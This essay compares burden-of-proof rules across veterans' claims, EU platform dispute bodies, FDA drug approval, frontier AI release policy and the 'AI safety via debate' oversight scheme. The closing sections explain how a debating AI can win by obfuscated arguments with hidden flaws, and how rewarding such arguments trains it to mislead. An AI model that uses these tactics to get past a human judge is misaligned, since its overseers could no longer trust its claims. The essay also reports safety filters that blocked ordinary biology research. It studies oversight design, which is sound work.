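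The two schemes also differ in who bears the risk of error. In *Gilbert*, the court described the public as accepting that risk out of gratitude to veterans. A tie that went to a miner or a dock worker could instead mean that a private employer paid for an illness it might not have caused. But Congress created the black lung programme because coal dust had made hundreds of thousands of miners ill, and *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich collieries*, a West Virginia Law Review article on the ruling, calls the law humanitarian and remedial.

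After the ruling, a judge who reconsidered an old award had to weigh the evidence again and could not simply turn a tie into a loss. That was sensible, because the number of ties depends partly on the rule. A judge has little reason to look for a small difference between two doctors' opinions when a tie means an award, and more reason when a tie means no award.

### When the platform keeps the post

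Unlike officials deciding a veteran's claim, who have too many opinions to choose from, the bodies that settle disputes between users and online platforms often have nothing to examine. Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a platform's decision to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Users can complain that a platform removed their post, suspended their account or left up a post they had reported. They pay little or nothing. The rulings are not binding, but platforms must engage with the process in good faith.

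Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the body may make a "default decision" for the user. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it did so 7,378 times between April 2025 and March 2026, which was 72% of its 10,285 rulings. Users won about 88% of all rulings, and four in five of those wins were defaults.

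| Type of dispute | Rulings | Default decisions | Share users won after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | About 5,200 | About 5,000 | 35% |
| Removed post | Nearly 1,800 | About two thirds | 52% |
| Reported post left up | More than 3,200 | About 1,100 | 63% |
| All | 10,285 | 7,378 | 59% |

Default decisions have become more common. Judging by RTÉ's figures, they made up about half of all rulings in the centre's first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025. Other bodies have the same difficulty. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, decided 66% of its cases about restricted content on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user.

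Some platforms tell the centre that they cannot find the post that led to a suspension. Others send material of little use, such as the user's profile text. YouTube said in 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two have since agreed on terms, and YouTube has begun to send content. The objection was not unreasonable, but the user should not be disadvantaged by a disagreement between the platform and the centre.

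The default follows Hay and Spier's reasoning, since the platform has the post or is best placed to find it, but a user can win by default without being right. Users won only about a third of the suspension cases in which the centre saw the content. If the other 5,000 were similar, about two default decisions in three were wrong. Kaplan's formula would still favour the default if keeping someone banned by mistake does at least 1.9 times as much harm as restoring an account that broke the rules. However, the reviewed cases may be a poor guide, because a platform may find it easier to produce a post that clearly broke its rules. The suspensions it cannot document would then include a larger share of mistakes.

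The default is hardest to defend when a platform has left a post up. The user is then the person who complained, and a ruling in their favour means that the platform should remove what someone else wrote. The centre made about 1,100 of these rulings without seeing the posts, though it can sometimes see a post by opening the link the user supplied. When it cannot, a default ruling against the platform also goes against the post's author, who is an affected person too. A safer rule would be to close such a case without a ruling, or to recommend only that the platform look at the post again.

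### Winning without getting anything

Platforms do not consistently report whether they carry out the centre's rulings, so it does not know how many take effect. It knows more about the disputes brought by three civil society organisations that track hate speech. The centre reviewed the post in more than 1,000 of these disputes and ruled against the platform in 68% of them. It knows of only a "handful" of cases in which a platform carried out its decision. Platforms rejected the rest or did not answer. Individual users sometimes do better. In March 2026 Meta restored an artistic nude after a Czech photographer had complained the previous December.

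User Rights has better data. By its main measure, platforms ended up handling 64.9% of cases as it recommended, with nearly 90% at TikTok and around 13% at Meta's platforms. This measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Counting only complainants who got what they wanted, the rate was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that advises platforms, so all of them have an interest in the system's success. The low figures at Meta are more credible because they are unflattering to the system.

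A user who wins by default stays suspended if the platform does not respond. The platform's original decision is therefore the default outcome in practice, as it is while the dispute is pending, even though the formal default favours the user. The centre hears from frustrated users in this position every week.

A rule that makes a party lose if it withholds evidence works only if losing is worse for that party than producing the evidence. Here a platform that sends the post has to find it and may lose after a review, while one that sends nothing loses automatically but can ignore the ruling. The platform pays for the procedure either way. This weak incentive probably explains part of the rise in default decisions, but technical trouble also explains some of it. Eder and colleagues describe platforms that struggle to trace their own moderation decisions, and a Hungarian body whose link to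 its main platform had faults throughout 2025.

Regulators have some ways to make losing a dispute more consequential for platforms. Platforms must publish the share of rulings they carry out, and a regulator can compare their figures with those of the dispute bodies. The Act also lists carrying out these rulings among the ways the largest platforms can reduce the risks they pose to society. The European Commission, regulators, platforms and dispute bodies are discussing common standards during 2026. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* also outlines possible measures.

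### Volume, delay and cost

Generous defaults can attract weak claims, but the default is probably not the main reason that disputes at Appeals Centre Europe have increased. The centre received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March and 43,000 in the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Over the same period it began to accept disputes about Instagram, suspended accounts and scams, and organisations began to submit cases in large numbers. A default win also rarely restores an account, so it is a poor reason to bring a weak claim.

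Inadmissible cases are the clearest sign of wasted effort, because someone must read each complaint before rejecting it. User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible, about half of them because the dispute fell outside Article 21. The bodies' caseload is still tiny beside that of the platforms' own appeal systems. Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through those systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to the European law journal eucrim. In the same period the certified bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases.

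Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to rule, within the Act's limit of 90. A platform that does not respond can use up the first 30 days. Disputes end sooner when the platform reconsiders at the start, as happened in 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, including more than half of the cases at one platform and about 2% at another.

The platforms pay for the system whether they win or lose. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this way of charging now rewards quantity over quality, and want researchers to study it before the flaw becomes fatal. Their concern is plausible for default decisions. If a body earns the same fee for a default as for a full review, it earns more per hour when the platform sends nothing, so it has little financial reason to press the platform for the post, even though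 the user needs a reviewed decision more than a quick win. Lower fees for default decisions would remove that incentive, but they would also make it cheaper for a platform to withhold the post. A platform could instead pay a surcharge for failing to supply content, which would go to the regulator and not to the body that made the ruling.

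## Approval before use: drugs and frontier AI models

Unlike a veteran, who wins if the medical evidence is nearly equal, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. It may not sell the drug while the FDA remains unsure, but it can try again with another trial. This default protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from patients who need them until the FDA is persuaded.

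### How silence stopped counting as approval

Under a 1938 law, drug makers had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. They could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, could not tell from the company's data whether the drug was safe. If she had done nothing for 60 days, it would have gone on sale. She kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In late 1961 doctors in Europe linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company soon withdrew its application.

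Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required makers to prove that a drug worked, using "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies. The amendments also required the FDA to approve each drug expressly. If the FDA misses its 180-day deadline to act, the drug stays off the market.

### Peltzman's estimate and the replies

Thalidomide was a failure of safety, but the fiercest criticism of the 1962 amendments concerns the requirement to prove efficacy. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced an average of about 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in the magazine Reason, he also found that the amendments had not reduced the share of new drugs that did not work, had doubled the cost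 of developing a drug, and had added $50 million a year to drug prices by weakening competition. Peltzman put the net cost, in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented, at $300–400 million a year.

Such losses are easy to overlook. A patient injured by a bad drug can sue or go to the newspapers, but someone who dies while a good drug is under review may never have heard of it. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to ask for one more study. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), written by critics of the agency, concludes that the FDA does more harm than good. Part of its evidence comes from "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved.

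Economists disputed Peltzman's study early on, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the same journal. One difficulty is that the thalidomide disaster would have made companies more cautious under any law. Economists who later compared America with Britain found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, but that the decline was steeper in America. The amendments therefore probably explain only part of the decline. A simple count of new drugs also gives a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough.

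The FDA's review of drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 counts against Peltzman's view that the market already weeded out useless products. By 1984 the agency had classed about 1,050 of some 3,400 as not effective. However, it put drugs in this class when their makers failed to prove efficacy, so the total may include drugs that worked but that nobody had tested properly.

The more recent *Peltzman Revisited* supports Peltzman's concern about delay. It finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This case is special because a pandemic makes each month of waiting unusually harmful.

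Uncertainty alone does not justify waiting. Suppose a new drug has a 60% chance of saving 500 lives a year and a 40% chance of causing 300 deaths a year through side effects. Selling it now saves an expected 180 lives a year (0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 300). If a one-year trial would settle the question, waiting gives up those 180 lives but avoids an expected 120 deaths in every later year. Waiting is better if the drug would stay in use for more than a year and a half after the trial. If no trial could settle the question, or if the company could run an equally good one while selling the drug, waiting would lose lives with no benefit.

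### One null result, opposite decisions

A trial that finds no significant effect can support either side, depending on who has the burden of proof. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models and the internet completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

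The trial left open whether AI helped, because so few people finished that the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of producing a significant result. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a wide margin of error. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps.

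| Decision | Who must persuade | What they must show | Outcome on this trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the AI as a proven laboratory tutor | The seller | It helps novices | Not yet |
| Restrict the AI as dangerous | The regulator | It helps novices | No restriction |
| Release the AI without extra safeguards | The developer | It gives novices little help | Not yet |

To succeed in the last row, the developer would need a different kind of trial. The developer would have to state in advance the largest effect it considers harmless, then show that the real effect is smaller. Drug companies do something similar when they test whether a new medicine is not much worse than an old one. If the limit were a 1.5-fold increase and only 6% of people finished the tasks, the trial would need roughly 2,400 participants to have a good chance of success, even if AI made no difference. A developer will pay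 for a trial that large only if it would lose the dispute without one.

The choice of test also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on tasks done entirely at a computer. Doing well on these tasks does not mean someone could do the laboratory work. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

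### When a developer cannot rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including programs that screen requests and answers, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy requires these safeguards if a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on the relevant tests, and that Anthropic applied the safeguards because it "could not rule out the need" for them. The company said it might remove them if further testing showed that they were unnecessary.

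This default lies between releasing the model without restrictions and refusing to release it. Most customers could use the model as usual, and the doubt mainly affected those whose legitimate requests the screening programs blocked by mistake.

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest models as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons, but it was uncertain about a higher threshold, CB-2. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a *novel* chemical or biological weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November it put Mythos 5.2 below the threshold too.

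In 2025 doubt led Anthropic to act as if a model had crossed a threshold, but in 2026 it classed models as below one despite its doubts. This makes less practical difference than it sounds, because the company sells the public a version called Fable, which has strict biological safeguards, and gives the less restricted Mythos only to vetted users. Since February 2026 its policy has also put less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of one of the company's safety reports. An overall assessment can take more evidence into account, but outsiders have more difficulty seeing which way an unresolved question counts.

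### Doubts about the tests

Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.2 rested partly on exercises in which teams of experts used the model on research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model's assessments of originality were often wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but asks what result would have crossed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His first point is more damaging, because without a stated figure nobody outside the company can tell what standard of proof it applied.

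*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence. The company had relied on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources. They found no sign that any third party had checked the company's conclusion.

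The way a threshold is defined also favors one outcome. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-written summary of a forum post, argues that nobody can ethically test whether a model could help someone build a working weapon from start to finish. A developer can therefore conclude "not crossed" by pointing to a single missing step, while the opposite conclusion requires evidence about the whole process. The post proposes warning levels tied to things a developer can measure, such as how much time the model saves or how often experts must correct it. Once a model reached such a level, the developer would have to justify *not* adding safeguards. This would reverse the burden of proof, and outsiders could check whether the level had been reached.

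Drug companies also run their own trials, but the FDA decides whether the results are good enough. Anthropic is both the interested party and the adjudicator. It earns money when it releases the model, and it also designs the tests, judges the results, and writes the policy that determines what follows, which it can change. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of altering an earlier commitment around the release of Opus 4, although one reader suggested that the company might not technically have broken the commitment because the safeguards were only precautionary.

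### What precaution costs users

The safeguards on Anthropic's models have caused losses of the type Peltzman described. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked because it can be hard to distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary research. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes the effect on a computer scientist who maintains a widely used program for analysing genetic data. He asked Fable to help rewrite the program in another programming language, but the safeguards rejected the request at once and offered to pass it to an older model.

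In August Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% but kept those on sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The correction took only two months, partly because Patro and others like him knew immediately that the safeguards had stopped them, whereas patients seldom know which drug they are missing.

### Amodei's proposals

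Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to take some of these decisions away from companies. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 he compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which already have binding safety rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, outlined legislation for frontier models, the most capable ones, and rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

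The newsletter commentary *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the proposal would work. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine it for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners work inside banks. The government could block a release or a training run, and a qualified agency would hold back models that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei also recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors.

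Parekh calls the blocking power close to a licence to train, since an agency could use it even without an imminent danger. In October, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shown lawmakers an earlier draft bill that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. Under that wording, the government would presumably have to show the danger before acting. A rule requiring safeguards to match a model's capabilities could put the burden on the developer instead, but only if the statute says who loses when the agency cannot tell whether the safeguards are good enough.

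Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. The events of June 2026 support his view. Patro recounts that three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it and Mythos. Anthropic could no longer serve non-US citizens, and because it could not check every user's citizenship, it withdrew the models. It restored access after a couple of weeks of negotiation.

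David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of many small, customised models cannot. The history of drug regulation offers some support for this argument. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation had been a major factor in making drug innovation costlier and riskier, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. But Amodei's rules are for frontier models, whose developers already spend enormous sums on training, so the strength of the objection depends on which models a law covers. Exempting small developers would also leave a risk in place, since VandeHei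 and Allen report that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

Anthropic itself has not adopted the full wait. It will hold back each new frontier model for 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His figures are the best argument for a legal requirement, because a wait that applied to every American developer would not make any of them fall behind the others, although foreign competitors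 would still gain time.

### What happens when time runs out

When approval must wait until a question is resolved, the rules need some way to prevent an agency from leaving the question open forever. EU merger control uses strict deadlines. Companies planning a large merger must notify the European Commission and generally may not complete the deal until it decides. The Commission has 25 working days for a first examination, and normally another 90 if it has serious doubts. It can get extra time in certain circumstances. If it misses the deadline, the merger is treated as compatible with the common market under Article 10(6) of Regulation 139/2004 and can go ahead.

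| Regime | Time allowed | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938–1962 | 60 days, extendable to 180 | The company may sell |
| US drugs since 1962 | 180 days | The drug stays off the market |
| EU mergers | 25 working days, then normally 90 more | The merger may go ahead |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days | The company may use the model to build its successors, unless another rule stops it |

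The Commission must meet a deadline in merger control, but the deadline does not create a presumption in favor of mergers. In a 2008 case about the merger of Sony's and Bertelsmann's music businesses, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission must decide either way on the evidence. The court treated Article 10(6) as an exception that serves the need for speed.

Approval by silence gives companies a reason to be slow or confusing. EU law therefore starts the clock only when the notification is complete, and lets the Commission stop it when a company fails to supply information. Kelsey gained time in the same way when applications were incomplete. Companies often spend months in talks with the Commission before formally notifying a merger, so the deadline limits the total delay less than the table suggests.

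Since 1992, the FDA has had a weaker remedy for delay than automatic approval. Drug companies pay fees that fund its reviewers, and in return the agency aims to finish a set share of reviews on time, usually within ten months for an ordinary application. If it misses a target, it faces criticism, but the unproven drug does not go on sale.

Which remedy suits frontier AI depends on how easily a mistake can be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. If the agency missed its deadline for a model on the company's servers, the model could be released with safeguards like those Anthropic put on Opus 4, so that neither the developer nor the agency would gain much from delay. That would not work for a decision about training, because programs that screen customers' requests do not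 restrict a model that a company uses internally to build the next one. An agency that ran out of time there would have to either allow the work or stop it.

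## AI debate: what the rules do when the judge cannot decide

An agency that cannot assess a frontier model could ask another AI system for help, but it would then have to decide whether to believe that system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue against each other before a human judge, and developers train both using the judge's verdict as the reward. A court's error harms one litigant, but if the judge of a training debate cannot resolve the dispute and rewards a misleading argument, the system that made it becomes more likely to use such arguments with everyone it later serves.

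### One winner, whatever the judge knows

Two AI systems each see a question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge then picks the system that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum. In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali. Alaska's advocate points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objections down to a fact that a layperson can check, so the judge never compares the two places in full.

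The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a system defends a false result with a 100-step calculation that contains one mistake. Its opponent says which half of the calculation is wrong, then which half of that half, and after at most seven rounds the judge has a single step to check. A million steps would take 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited computing power can decide a huge class of problems in this way. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to read only a tiny part of such a debate, and that this part grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Neither result helps an opponent who cannot tell which half contains the mistake.

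The judge has to name a winner, but the basic rules do not say who wins if the judge cannot tell. The default outcome therefore depends on the judge's habits. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already believes a false statement might not let any argument change that belief. In an unresolved debate, the judge's prior belief acts as an unwritten presumption. If the judge tossed a coin instead, a system with a bad case would lose clear debates but win half of the muddled ones, so it would learn to muddle them.

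The proposal includes some rules for questions the judge cannot decide. Both systems may give the same answer, and either may resign. Irving and colleagues also want the judge to reward a system that admits ignorance, provided it can show that its ignorance is justified. Suppose the question is who will win a long board game, and the debate allows only 100 moves. One system says the game will go on too long to settle. The two then play, and the plea of ignorance fails if the opponent wins within 100 moves and stands otherwise. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if pleading ignorance is always rewarded, and that developers may not notice when a system should have pleaded ignorance and did not.

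### A hundred steps and one hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people debating physics questions could often defend a wrong answer with an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate. The person making the argument need not know where the flaw is either.

Such arguments are easy to build. A debater who has to defend a false claim picks a related statement that has about an even chance of being true, then asserts both that the statement is true and that it implies the claim. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody can say which without settling the statement itself. A slightly more elaborate version splits each assertion in two again and still leaves only one false, even after seven rounds of splitting have produced 128 assertions.

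Barnes and Christiano illustrate the honest critic's difficulty with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing the factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but cannot reliably say which without finding the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that the proof behind the quick test must contain a mistake, without saying where. A judge might see through this argument, since mathematicians can check a proof far more easily than they can factor such a number. Barnes and Christiano found no such clue in the physics debates.

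When the judge cannot decide, the winner depends on who bears the burden of persuasion. Suppose there are 200 arguments of 100 steps each, of which half are sound and half contain one flaw. The critic doesn't know where the flaws are and can ask the judge to examine only one step per argument. If an argument stands unless the critic refutes it, all 100 sound arguments stand, and so do about 99 of the 100 flawed ones. If the judge must instead check every step before accepting an argument, but has time for only ten, all 200 fail.

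Checking a few steps barely helps. If the judge checks ten steps of one of these arguments and finds nothing wrong, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to about 53%. After 50 steps it is 67%. If accepting a false argument does nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, Kaplan's formula puts the threshold for acceptance at 90%, and the judge has to check 89 steps without finding an error to reach it.

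Random checks work much better on an argument that can survive a few mistakes. If the conclusion would be false only when at least 20 of the 100 steps were wrong, ten random checks would expose a false argument about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debated argument only if it is small enough to search or would take many flaws to fail. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments that meet neither condition.

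Requiring the critic to name a faulty step gives the critic a burden of production, like the one the sub-postmasters faced. Without this rule, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument by claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano had already written other rules for doubtful debates. A debater who wants to examine a claim further gives up a small part of its score, and if neither will, the debate ends there. Barnes and Christiano also replaced the single winner with a score for accurate probabilities. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the judge picks the better forecast each time, the exaggerator wins 98 times in 100. Under a logarithmic score, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 in each of those 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, so exaggerating lowers its average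 score. This scoring rewards debaters for reporting their uncertainty accurately, but it does not help anyone find the flaw.

### Verifiers that reject unless convinced

Computer scientists have an older model of a weak judge facing a powerful party it cannot trust, called an *interactive proof*. A prover with great computing power tries to convince a verifier with little that a statement is true. The verifier rejects the statement unless the exchange convinces it, so the prover has the burden of persuasion.

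*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies the two standard guarantees of this field to debate. *Completeness* means that if a statement is true, an honest debater arguing for it will convince the verifier with at least a certain probability, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, no debater can convince the verifier of it with more than a certain, lower probability. These guarantees limit the two kinds of error whose harms Kaplan weighed.

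One of their protocols accepts true statements at least 60% of the time and false ones at most 40% of the time. If the verifier ran the debate 101 times and went with the majority, it would be right about 98% of the time. Repetition helps because the verifier's errors are random and differ from run to run, whereas a person who cannot follow an argument will probably misunderstand it every time.

A verifier may reject a statement because it is false or because the prover failed to prove it. To establish that a statement is false, one has to ask for a proof of its negation.

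### Writing out every step

Earlier theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and so could always find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In the basic protocol, one system writes out every step of its reasoning in a form that a person could check. Its opponent reads all of it and may name one step as wrong. The verifier then checks only that step. If the step is right, or the opponent names none, the answer stands.

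This puts the burden on the critic, as the presumption that computers work put it on the subpostmasters in the Horizon cases. Unlike them, the critic has the full record and can read it. If an argument has 100 written steps, the critic checks all 100 and finds the flaw, and the human judge checks only that step. But if both AI systems have the same blind spot, the critic will miss the flaw and the false argument will stand.

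People often disagree about a step in a debate, and one version of the protocol allows for this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a system that reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The system excludes one study as clearly flawed and estimates that three in four people would agree. If the opponent challenges this, human raters judge the study, and the system wins if about three quarters of them call it flawed. A split among the raters still settles the challenge, because the system had to predict that split.

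The number of human judgements depends on K, a measure of how much the final answer can shift when the raters' probabilities shift slightly, and does not grow with the length of the argument. With the constants printed in the protocol, a single challenge would require millions of judgements even if K were 1. Proofs often use generous constants, so a practical version might need far fewer.

The larger difficulty is writing out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post, explains why this may be infeasible for systems that rely on shortcuts they learned in training. Suppose a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person, so the full record has a million steps. Listing the 1,000 shortcuts and expanding only the one the critic picks would take 2,000 steps. But a critic who does not know which shortcut is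 wrong has to expand them all, so an obfuscated argument can succeed again.

The post suggests making a system show that it can do what it claims. If the system claims to know the factors of a number like RSA-2048, the critic could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the system about the factors of the product. The critic knows the answer, so it can tell whether the copy does. If the copy fails, the system was probably bluffing about the original number. One reader objected that a system might know the factors of the original number but not those of the test number. The reply conceded that the researchers did not know how to make the method work in general. For some problems, the critic cannot construct a test with a known answer.

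### Putting a price on doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, took another route, which lets the critic win without finding the flaw. In a July 2026 revision they corrected an error in the main theorem. The two systems have different jobs. A *prover* answers a yes-or-no question and argues for the answer, while an *estimator* only states probabilities. The revised protocol works as follows:

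1. The prover answers, and the estimator states how likely it thinks "yes" is. The prover gets a small opening reward, with a probability equal to the one the estimator gave its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply a different probability for the main claim than the estimator first gave, the prover gains in proportion to the gap if it predicted the direction, and loses if it predicted the opposite.
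4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with larger rewards.
5. When a claim is simple enough, a human judges it, and the prover gains or loses according to the gap between the human's verdict and the estimate.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the 100-step argument with one hidden flaw, suppose for simplicity that the prover presents all the steps in one round. The estimator says that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that it does not know which, so it gives each step a 99% chance of being right. These estimates are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them and must instead pick a step and claim that 99% is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the step is right and the prover gains 0.01. In the other case the step is flawed and the prover loses 0.99, so its average gain is zero.

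A dishonest estimator could make the same claim about a *sound* 100-step argument. The honest prover would then gain 0.01 every time, because every step is right. Whether this gain deters the estimator depends on the argument's *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of a given size in the subclaims' probabilities can cause an error at most ρ times as large in the conclusion's probability. When all 100 steps have to be right, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that the conclusion is false.

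Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find it effective. The majority disappears if 15 of the 60 are wrong, so an estimator who denies the conclusion must assign each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong. This argument has a ρ of 4. Developers set ρ in advance, and with a single round of subclaims the opening reward is 1/ρ². If they set ρ to 4, an estimator who accepts a sound argument gives the prover a reward of 0.0625.

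| Sound argument | Doubt needed about each step | Estimator's loss if it denies the conclusion | Estimator's loss if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all of which must be right | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| 90 studies, 60 of them favourable | 25% for each favourable study | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The estimator does better by accepting the claim about the studies and denying the 100-step argument, although both are sound. Developers could protect the long argument by setting ρ to 100, but the opening reward would then be 0.0001, a signal so weak that training would take very many debates.

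The theorem covers much subtler tricks than one flaw in a random place. For any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities that prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. The estimator needs a multiple of the prover's computation, and this multiple does not depend on how hard the subclaims are to settle. But the multiple includes the factor q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims, 1,536 for three and more than ten billion for ten.

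The prover therefore cannot present 100 steps at once. If it repeatedly splits them in half, it needs seven rounds with a ρ of 2 in each, and the opening reward is 1/256. When every step in the chain matters, this is no better than picking steps at random, and the protocol saves effort only on more stable arguments.

The proof also gives developers no practical way to build the estimator. It shows that a good one exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one needs the true answers, so developers have to hope that training will find one.

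### Useful or safe

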